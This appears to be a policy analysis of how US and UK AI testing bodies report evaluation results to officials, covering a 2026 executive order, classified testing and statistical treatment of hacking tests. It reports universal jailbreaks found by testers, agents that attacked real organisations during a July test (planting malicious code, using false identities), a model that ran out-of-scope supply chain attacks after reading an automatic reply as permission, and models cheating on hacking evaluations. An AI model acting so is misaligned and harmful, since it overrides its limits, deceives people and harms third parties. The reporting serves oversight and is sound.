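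The NSA director's power is also ambiguous. Trump gave the director "such a determination" just after mentioning the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. This could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both. An official who did both could move the threshold to include or exclude a particular model, and nobody outside the classified process could tell.

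Budd read the order as also letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. The text is less clear, because it makes all three secretaries responsible for sharing them. If the Treasury wanted to show researchers a result and the NSA objected, the order would not settle the dispute, although the NSA would probably win if the result came from its own secret work. The order does not mention sharing assessments with the President, Congress or allied governments. The President may hear about them anyway, since the science adviser and the National Cyber Director work in the White House and must be consulted on designations.

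Another part of the order comes closest to providing a record of fixes. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm software flaws, decide which repairs were most urgent and help distribute them. This could protect a hospital's records system from an attack by a model, but it does not cover weaknesses in the model's own safeguards. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

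Suppose the NSA's director designates an imaginary model, Larch, as a covered frontier model, and its developer gives the government the full 30 days of access. On day 20, the testers use Larch to break into a simulated water utility. On day 25, the developer adds a filter, and on day 30 it gives Larch to its first outside partners. The government has five days to attack the filter, but the order does not require it to try. The order also does not require anyone to record whether the problem was fixed or to tell the President about it.

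The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for early access under it.

### The pause in public reports

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the new order into effect. The pause sounded temporary, and the order's deadline for setting up the testing process was 1 August. But in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI had published two assessments of Chinese models in July, which suggests that the pause had exceptions or applied only to American models.

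The government was closely involved in several American releases during those weeks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. CAISI's public evaluations that summer, however, were of Chinese models.

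Senator Budd accepted much of the administration's case for secrecy. In the letter, which his office published, he praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or corrupt the data used to train it. But he thought the NSA and CAISI could work together, and that publishing findings helped the outside researchers and companies that also test models. He asked for publication "to the extent possible," which would have let the White House withhold anything dangerous.

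In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press (AP). By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The AP did not report any answer to Congress, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

### The unpublished framework

The order also required a voluntary framework describing for developers how early access would work. A White House official said the administration completed it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it.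 It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

Even the companies at the meeting may not know exactly what they agreed to consider. Industry had commented on a draft, but the White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the final text, so they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

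People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This may be broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, one source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

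The framework leaves out open-weight models, which the government can test without permission once they are released. But testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Under the framework, an American company could release the weights of a model capable of attacking corporate networks without being asked to let the government test it first.

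During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These are sensible protections for the developer's property, but none of the press accounts mentions a log of what the testers found and how the developer responded. The accounts also suggest that several administration officials would share the review, so it may be unclear who must write up the result.

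The White House reportedly encouraged companies to submit models for testing as close to public release as possible. This would make the findings more relevant, since testers would see nearly the same model as the public, but it would also leave developers less time to fix any problems the testers found.

Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models. These incidents happened outside the government's tests, but a senior official reading about a model's dangers would want to know about them.

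Critics objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and argued that the government could not regulate such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticized the decision, so the objections did not come only from supporters of stricter regulation. Companies outside the meeting would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported a related worry that the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

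### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

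Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. It can coordinate and recommend, but its members have to rely on powers they already hold elsewhere. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that it could do much. Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

The White House has released few details about the Force, so the details of its charter here come from press accounts. According to the Hindustan Times, the Force has 120 days to send the President a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force is also to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and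 the water supply, and whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force agreed to commission a separate study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the study is to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", among other concerns. The council can draw on experts outside the government, but it is not independent of the President. Trump established it by executive order and appointed its first members, as the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) explains. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, serves on the council and is also an outside participant in the Force,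 so he may help write the study and then discuss it with the people who requested it.

The President should therefore receive at least one broad account of AI risk, which the rescinded annual report might not have given him. But a study of risks does not have to cover which models the government tested, what it found in each, or which problems remain unresolved. The authors could include all of this if they had access to the classified results. They could also review the government's test methods, though the published description does not call for it. Unless the Force makes the study a regular exercise, there will be no second report to show whether anything improved.

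The Force's plan for incidents may be more useful. The Force intends to develop procedures for AI companies to warn the government early and notify it systematically of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 17 October, Clayton called incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. He cited Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. The instruction was clear, but a report to the President would also need to include whether Anthropic had followed it and how anyone had checked.

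The Force cannot rely solely on the companies' own audits. Six companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September, each agreeing to use an independent external auditor and to set up a board committee to receive the auditor's reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An auditor could therefore tell a company's directors that its safeguards had failed without telling the government. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises, according to the Associated Press.

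### The center's second reporting line

The White House may have become involved in running CAISI before the order. In April, according to the Associated Press, the center got a new director who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Also around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarized in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd addressed his letter to both men.

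By 12 October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously and did not name the office. The AP may have been describing the same arrangement that The Information reported, or a wider one.

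The center's reporting line to the White House is informal, whereas a formal duty to report usually specifies who must write the report, who receives it and when it is due. The center's staff could now tell the White House about a finding by telephone, then send a differently worded account through NIST and the Commerce Department. If a White House official asked them to soften the second version, there might be no record of the request. The arrangement creates this risk, but the Associated Press did not identify any finding that someone had changed.

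### Secrecy, influence and independence

Secrecy is easiest to defend for transcripts of successful attacks and for the test tasks. If the tasks leaked, a developer could train its model on them, which would make the scores much less informative. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the government systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could themselves become targets. That risk is a reason for strict security, and perhaps for collecting less information.

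The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules and the totals. An attacker would learn little from how many models the government had tested or how many findings were still open. Publishing an exact threshold is more difficult, because a developer could make its model perform just below it to avoid review. But the administration could explain, without revealing any test questions, who reviews a model, what happens after a bad result and how a company can dispute it.

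Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, worried that treating model safety as a national security matter would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Associated Press reported that an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. A classified benchmark of hacking ability would not detect a problem like that, so an official who received only its results might never hear about it.

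The argument for bringing the center closer to the President is that its findings would reach people who can act on them. Supporters told the Associated Press that the arrangement could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, both of which it could use. The government's restrictions on Mythos 5 also show that the administration can do much more than CAISI can.

Officials may tailor their reports to what the White House prefers to hear. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times. A tester whose director lost the job within days would have an obvious reason to describe a bad result gently. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts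 would make policy.

Publishing findings helps protect them because outsiders can notice if the government changes its account. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers analyze crash tests, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since AI test results could show people how to cause harm in a way that crash test data does not. Publishing also doesn't make an evaluator independent. CAISI published its 2025 findings on DeepSeek alongside a statement from Lutnick that went well beyond the evidence.

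These aims conflict less than the debate suggests. The laboratory directors' classified reports on the nuclear stockpile go to the President and Congress, and the directors' superiors may not edit them. A similar rule for AI would keep dangerous details secret, give the evaluators the President's attention and make it harder to alter their findings. It would not satisfy people who want the results made public, but it would be much better than reporting by telephone to a White House office.

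### Bills on testing and reporting

A president can create or end a reporting duty alone, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's memorandum, but only Congress can create one that lasts until a later Congress repeals it. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory testing before release as an option for Congress, alongside continued reliance on voluntary cooperation. Several proposals would go further than the order, but they differ in what information Congress would receive.

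The most relevant bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Their original text would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. The Energy Secretary would be legally required to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight that drew on the test results, and to update it every year. But the plan's main purpose would be to propose how to regulate AI, so it could describe general trends in the tests without saying whether anyone had fixed a particular model. The Secretary would also decide whether to include the testers' own conclusions.

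The Congressional Research Service mentioned two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a House bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which was still a discussion draft in July, outlines rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

By late October, Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it covers companies' internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. These evaluations could give the government better evidence about a model, particularly if the evaluators had to retest any fixes. But an outside evaluator can report only on what the company lets it examine, and a senior official would still need someone in government to compare its findings with the classified ones.

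## The UK AI Security Institute: reports to ministers and to the public

UK AISI became more open about its findings in the same year that the White House made CAISI's more secret. Until December 2025, UK AISI had shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies", according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Since then it has published results for several named models and a candid account of a test that went wrong, but most of what it tells ministers remains private.

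### What ministers and Parliament receive

AISI describes itself as a directorate of its department, so its staff can brief ministers as other civil servants do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the purpose of informing British and international policy. The public can read many of the institute's reports, but no published rule appears to specify which findings must go to a minister, how soon or in what form. In the United States, Biden published a duty to report, but there is no sign that anyone delivered a report.

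The November letter to Andy Burnham is a rare example of advice from the institute to a minister that outsiders can read. Evidence about its other advice to ministers is indirect. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express, the institute works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for new threats, and some of its roughly 100 employees came from the intelligence agencies. A minister could therefore receive an account that combines test results with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, while the public would see at most the test results. In 2024 AISI described the ability to combine the two as an advantage of governments running their own tests.

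Parliament appears to receive the same published reports as everyone else. No statute requires the institute to send Parliament an annual account of its findings. Ministers answer for the institute in Parliament, where members can question them and committees can call them to give evidence. An MP could ask whether the institute had tested a particular model, but the minister could withhold details on grounds of national security or commercial confidentiality. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may see secret material, could ask about the institute's work with the intelligence agencies, but it is not public whether the committee has done so.

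The institute used to report to the public more regularly. AISI's *Fourth progress report* appeared in May 2024, about three months after the third, and covered topics including new publications, a San Francisco office and the size of the technical team. AISI's list of publications contains no fifth report. The series showed how fast the institute was growing, but a minister would have learned little from it about any particular model.

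### What the Aqua Book requires

British officials already have guidance on presenting uncertain analysis to decision-makers. The Treasury published *The Aqua Book* in 2015, after errors in government modelling contributed to the collapse of a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The guidance applies to government analysis in general.

Under the Aqua Book, analysts should identify and manage the uncertainties in their work, and report each result with its remaining uncertainty and limitations so that nobody relies on it for a purpose it cannot support. The duties of the official who commissions the work include explaining what it is for and understanding its limits before acting on it. Checking should be proportionate to the decision. A rough estimate may be enough for choosing which model to test next, but not for telling hospitals that a model is safe.

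A companion toolkit for government analysts distinguishes uncertainty due to chance, uncertainty due to missing knowledge, and uncertainty due to things nobody has thought of. All three arise in AI testing. A model that breaks into a practice network in three attempts out of ten might, by chance, succeed in five of the next ten. The testers may not know how it would do if security staff were watching the network. The model may also do something during the test that they never considered. Statistics can measure the role of chance, but not the difference security staff would make.

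The Aqua Book is guidance rather than law. Outsiders can check the institute's published reports against it, but not its private briefings.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines results from two years of tests on more than 30 models. It focuses mainly on models released between 2022 and October 2025, and covers hacking, chemistry and biology, models' ability to work without human help, loss of human control, safeguards and effects on society.

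AISI did not name the models or companies in its own results, because it wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare products. Anonymity probably also helps AISI keep the goodwill of companies that could withdraw access. But it limits what a minister can do with the results. For example, AISI's testers needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they did for another model released six months earlier. A minister whose department was about to buy one of the two would have to ask the institute privately which was which.

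That comparison was the most encouraging finding on safeguards. In both tests, the testers looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model using a weakness that was already public, while the later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The safeguards had clearly improved, but the difference in time depends heavily on whether a working attack was already public. If someone published the new attack, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

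AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Safeguards were much weaker outside biology and on open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably safer, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributed most of the variation to how much work companies put into their defenses, which ministers can ask them to change. It did not list which jailbreaks the companies had since fixed, so readers could not trace a particular weakness from discovery to retest.

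AISI was fairly direct about the limits of its testing. It wrote that it might be underestimating what models could do, because it often could not train them further and did not always build the best tools for them. To indicate how large the error could be, it reported that two weeks of concentrated work on the tools around one model raised that model's success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The tests were also simpler than real attacks, and some results came from model versions whose safeguards differed from those in the public versions.

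The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) was less careful, promising an authoritative picture of "what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do". The tests may underestimate a model, so they are weak evidence of what it cannot do. A minister who had read only the factsheet might take a low score as proof that a danger was absent.

The error bars show one standard error on either side of the average success rate. The testers usually gave each model ten attempts at each task and worked out a success rate for each task. They then calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. It estimates how far the average might have moved if they had chosen different tasks of the same kind. The bars cover the true average only about two-thirds of the time, so a reader who took them for the more familiar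 95% range would think the results about twice as precise as they were.

AISI did give a confidence interval for one important result. Among people without scientific training, those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus compared with those who used only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is a large effect, but it is smaller than a 4.7-fold increase in the chance of success. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the result would mean that about 54% of the AI group did, with an interval of 41% to 66%.

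Some of the figures went out of date within months. AISI estimated in the report that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and two newer models then exceeded even that trend. Over a year, the tasks become 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and 5.9 times as long at the revised one. AISI promised regular editions of the report, but had listed no second edition among its publications by 26 October 2026. It had corrected the figure in separate posts, which help ministers only if their staff notice them.

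### Three successes, then six

In April 2026 the institute published results from the first of several tests that showed how fast models were improving at hacking. The model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been announced on 7 April but not released to the public. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express. For a minister deciding whether to warn companies, early findings were probably more useful than a longer report in the summer.

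AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, the same number as in the test that the institute and CAISI later gave Kimi K3. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May, which finished six of ten attempts.

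Doubling the number of successes in a month sounds like a dramatic improvement. But ten attempts are few, and a minister should see how much chance could have affected each result. One common method is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with what the testers observed:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For April, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384, or about 36%, and the interval extends about 25 percentage points either way. For May, *p* is 0.6.

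| Version of Mythos Preview | Attempts finished | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30% | about 11% to 60% |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 60% | about 31% to 83% |

These runs alone do not establish that the newer version was better at this attack. The true success rate could have been 45% for both versions. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. A 95% interval for the change runs from roughly 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better.

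Other evidence suggests that the newer version of Mythos Preview was more capable. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had become stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the institute could not tell how good it was at attacking the industrial part. An adviser could reasonably tell a minister that the model had probably improved, but that nobody yet knew by how much.

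About 40 attempts with each version would have given the testers a good chance of detecting a change from 30% to 60%. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so more attempts would have taken time and money, though not much for a government. The institute could also have compared the average number of steps completed. An attempt that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 both count as failures in a simple tally, although they suggest very different levels of ability.

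The test network, like the one used for Kimi K3, had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. More attempts on the same network would not have answered that question, though AISI expected a larger token budget to improve the results. In July, AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, according to the one-line summary in its list of publications. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model succeeded as well as count its successes.

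### The live-internet incident of July 2026

Later in July, one of the institute's own tests caused a security incident. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents working on a hacking exercise had taken actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

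The testers had made 122 runs with seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. That is 8% of runs, but the average hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

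A Wilson interval would be misleading here because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and much of the activity came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The 21% figure fairly describes what happened in July but does not reliably predict what Mythos 5 would do elsewhere.

AISI explained that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking, to find out the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the error was only part of the explanation. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI could not be certain when the agents understood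 that their actions were real.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute stopped the runs on 28 July, within an hour of its security alert. A busy official might be reassured by the quick response and overlook the delay before the alert. The institute had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran, so only general security monitoring detected the activity. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) describes the event more bluntly, as the institute accidentally attacking other companies.

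AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring that could block forbidden actions, and checks that each task could be solved as intended. It also began auditing earlier tests for similar behavior it might have missed. It notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and contacted others affected. It planned an outside review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, but the two had not agreed on its scope.

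These are sensible responses, and outsiders can track some of them. On 1 October, according to its list of publications, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. As of 26 October, the list included no result from METR. An official would still need a single table showing the status of each promised change and the person responsible for it, because learning which changes are finished currently requires comparing three posts.

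### GPT-6 Astra with the filters off

In September the institute used what it had learned from the incident to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time on a fully simulated internet. It tested whether the model would, without being asked, carry out supply chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and Astra 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

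OpenAI's filters against hacking were off during these tests, so the results matter most to people who run powerful models without such filters, as developers and government testers sometimes do.

The testers also tried clearer instructions, specifying that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside that scope. The model often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a person who received the same reply might also think the decision was theirs, though few would choose to attack a stranger's software.

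According to Help Net Security, the institute considered simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices it is in a test may behave differently. It might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it thinks no real person can be hurt. The risk is realistic, since AISI had found in April that an agent in a closed test environment could work out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

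The news account gave percentages but left out the number of runs, which a minister would also need. A success rate of 29.2% could mean 7 successes in 24 runs or 14 in 48. The 95% Wilson interval would be about 15% to 49% for the smaller test and 18% to 43% for the larger one.

The institute cited OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are meant to block this behavior, as a corrective step and suggested that isolation and monitoring might also be necessary. It warned that these two measures could become less reliable as models improve. It also noted that tests modelled on earlier incidents cannot find failures that have never happened before, a source of uncertainty that confidence intervals do not cover.

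### A harder network

On 1 December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut another short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

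The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts runs from about 76% to 100%, so the result does not prove that a model always succeeds. A simpler textbook formula would give 100% to 100%, which is one reason to prefer Wilson's method for small samples. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is much more convincing than the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, because the newer models succeeded every time and the older one failed every time.

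The five hours in Engadget's headline was the time of the fastest run. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A security team planning how quickly it must respond would want both times.

In April the institute had promised tests with active monitoring, automatic protection on each computer and a live response to attacks. Zero Energy had the automatic protection, but no human or AI team responded to the intrusion. The institute disclosed this and several other conditions that made the attack easier. It had disabled the models' safeguards, turned off one of Windows' built-in defenses for technical reasons and used software without the latest security updates. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than intended, though without login details. The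 institute plans to correct this in the next version and to test attacks from outside and inside the network.

According to Mathur, the internet was off for all the runs. This is good evidence that the institute had changed its practice since July, at least for this test.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, published its own advice the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. A minister could use the two publications together more easily than the test report alone, because the institute described what the models had done and the agency explained how organizations should respond. According to Engadget, the agency advised them to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber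 risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. By that standard, the hacking figures in the first Trends Report are also outdated.

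## Recording fixes: government tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

UK AISI's published results mostly concern what models can do. When a government tester reports a weakness in a model's safeguards, the public learns what happened next mainly from the company that had to fix it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025, describe the companies' work with the American and British testers. OpenAI added later results in its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

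NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm that the work took place but refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither announcement gives the status of any finding.

### What the testers found

| Tests | Kind of weakness | Repair | Retest | Still unknown |
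|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Two security flaws that could expose a user's session | Within one business day | None reported | How well the repair worked |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 | More than a dozen reports, including universal jailbreaks and faulty product settings | Over repeated rounds, with no separate times | UK AISI tested successive versions | The status of each report |
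| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's filters, 2025 account | Five kinds, including universal jailbreaks | No times given | Testers saw later versions, but Anthropic gave no results | Which repairs worked |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A universal jailbreak for harmful cyber requests | Several updates, with no times | UK AISI could not verify the final version | Whether the jailbreak worked at launch |
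| UK AISI on GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round | OpenAI worked on the specific jailbreaks before launch | Several rounds, each with new jailbreaks | How many similar ones remain |

The fastest repair was to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It had two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but after more analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. A report written before that analysis would have rated the flaws as low severity. OpenAI repaired them within one business day of learning of them. Its account doesn't include a success rate for the attack after the repair, though the repair may well have worked and CAISI may have checked it privately.

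UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is better evidence because the testers kept returning to new versions. Some of their dozen or so reports led OpenAI to change its products, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters. UK AISI concluded that the whole system had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished. But a minister could not tell from this conclusion about the whole system whether OpenAI had fixed the problem in every report.

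The testers also had help that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI showed them how its safeguards worked, let them see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and turned off account bans. This probably made the safeguards look weaker than an ordinary attacker would find them. Evaluators should report this help beside the result, because a weakness that took experts with inside information several weeks to find is less urgent than one a stranger could find in an afternoon.

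Anthropic gave less detail about repairs. It patched a weakness to hidden instructions, and redesigned its safeguards after the testers found a universal jailbreak that exposed a wider problem. It also improved its filters in response to two kinds of disguised request. The testers built an automated system that produced another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it published. Anthropic did not say which institute found each weakness.

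GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of an unknown result. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from checking the final safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card and also reported that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak its other outside testers had found and verified. A hurried reader could easily mistake that for evidence that UK AISI's jailbreak no longer worked.

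Three months later, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks by launch. OpenAI made a stronger claim about the findings of four private testing firms, all of which it said it had mitigated. UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

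### Borrowed words for the outcome

Two American bodies, GAO and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), have spent decades recording what happened to their advice. GAO is the congressional auditor that reviewed the nuclear laboratories' methods. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

GAO (2009) uses three statuses: open, closed and implemented, and closed but not implemented. A recommendation stays open if the agency has done only part of the work. NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists more than a dozen statuses, which also show whether the Board finds the recipient's response acceptable. AI evaluators could adapt these to separate six outcomes that reports often blur:

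| Outcome | What it should mean | Nearest existing status | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and retested | The evaluator attacked the repaired version and found that the fix worked | NTSB: Closed, Acceptable Action | None of the five cases above gives enough detail |
| Partly mitigated | The risk is lower, but attacks still work or probably will | GAO: open | GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards |
| Risk accepted | A named person decided to tolerate the remaining risk | NTSB: Closed, Reconsidered, if the evaluator agrees | OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-5.6 |
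| Release restricted | The developer withheld the model, or some of its abilities, from some users | NTSB: an Acceptable Alternate status | GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
| Not resolved | Nobody has acted, or the fix failed | NTSB: Open, Await Response or Unacceptable Response | The last jailbreak in Anthropic's account, as of September 2025 |
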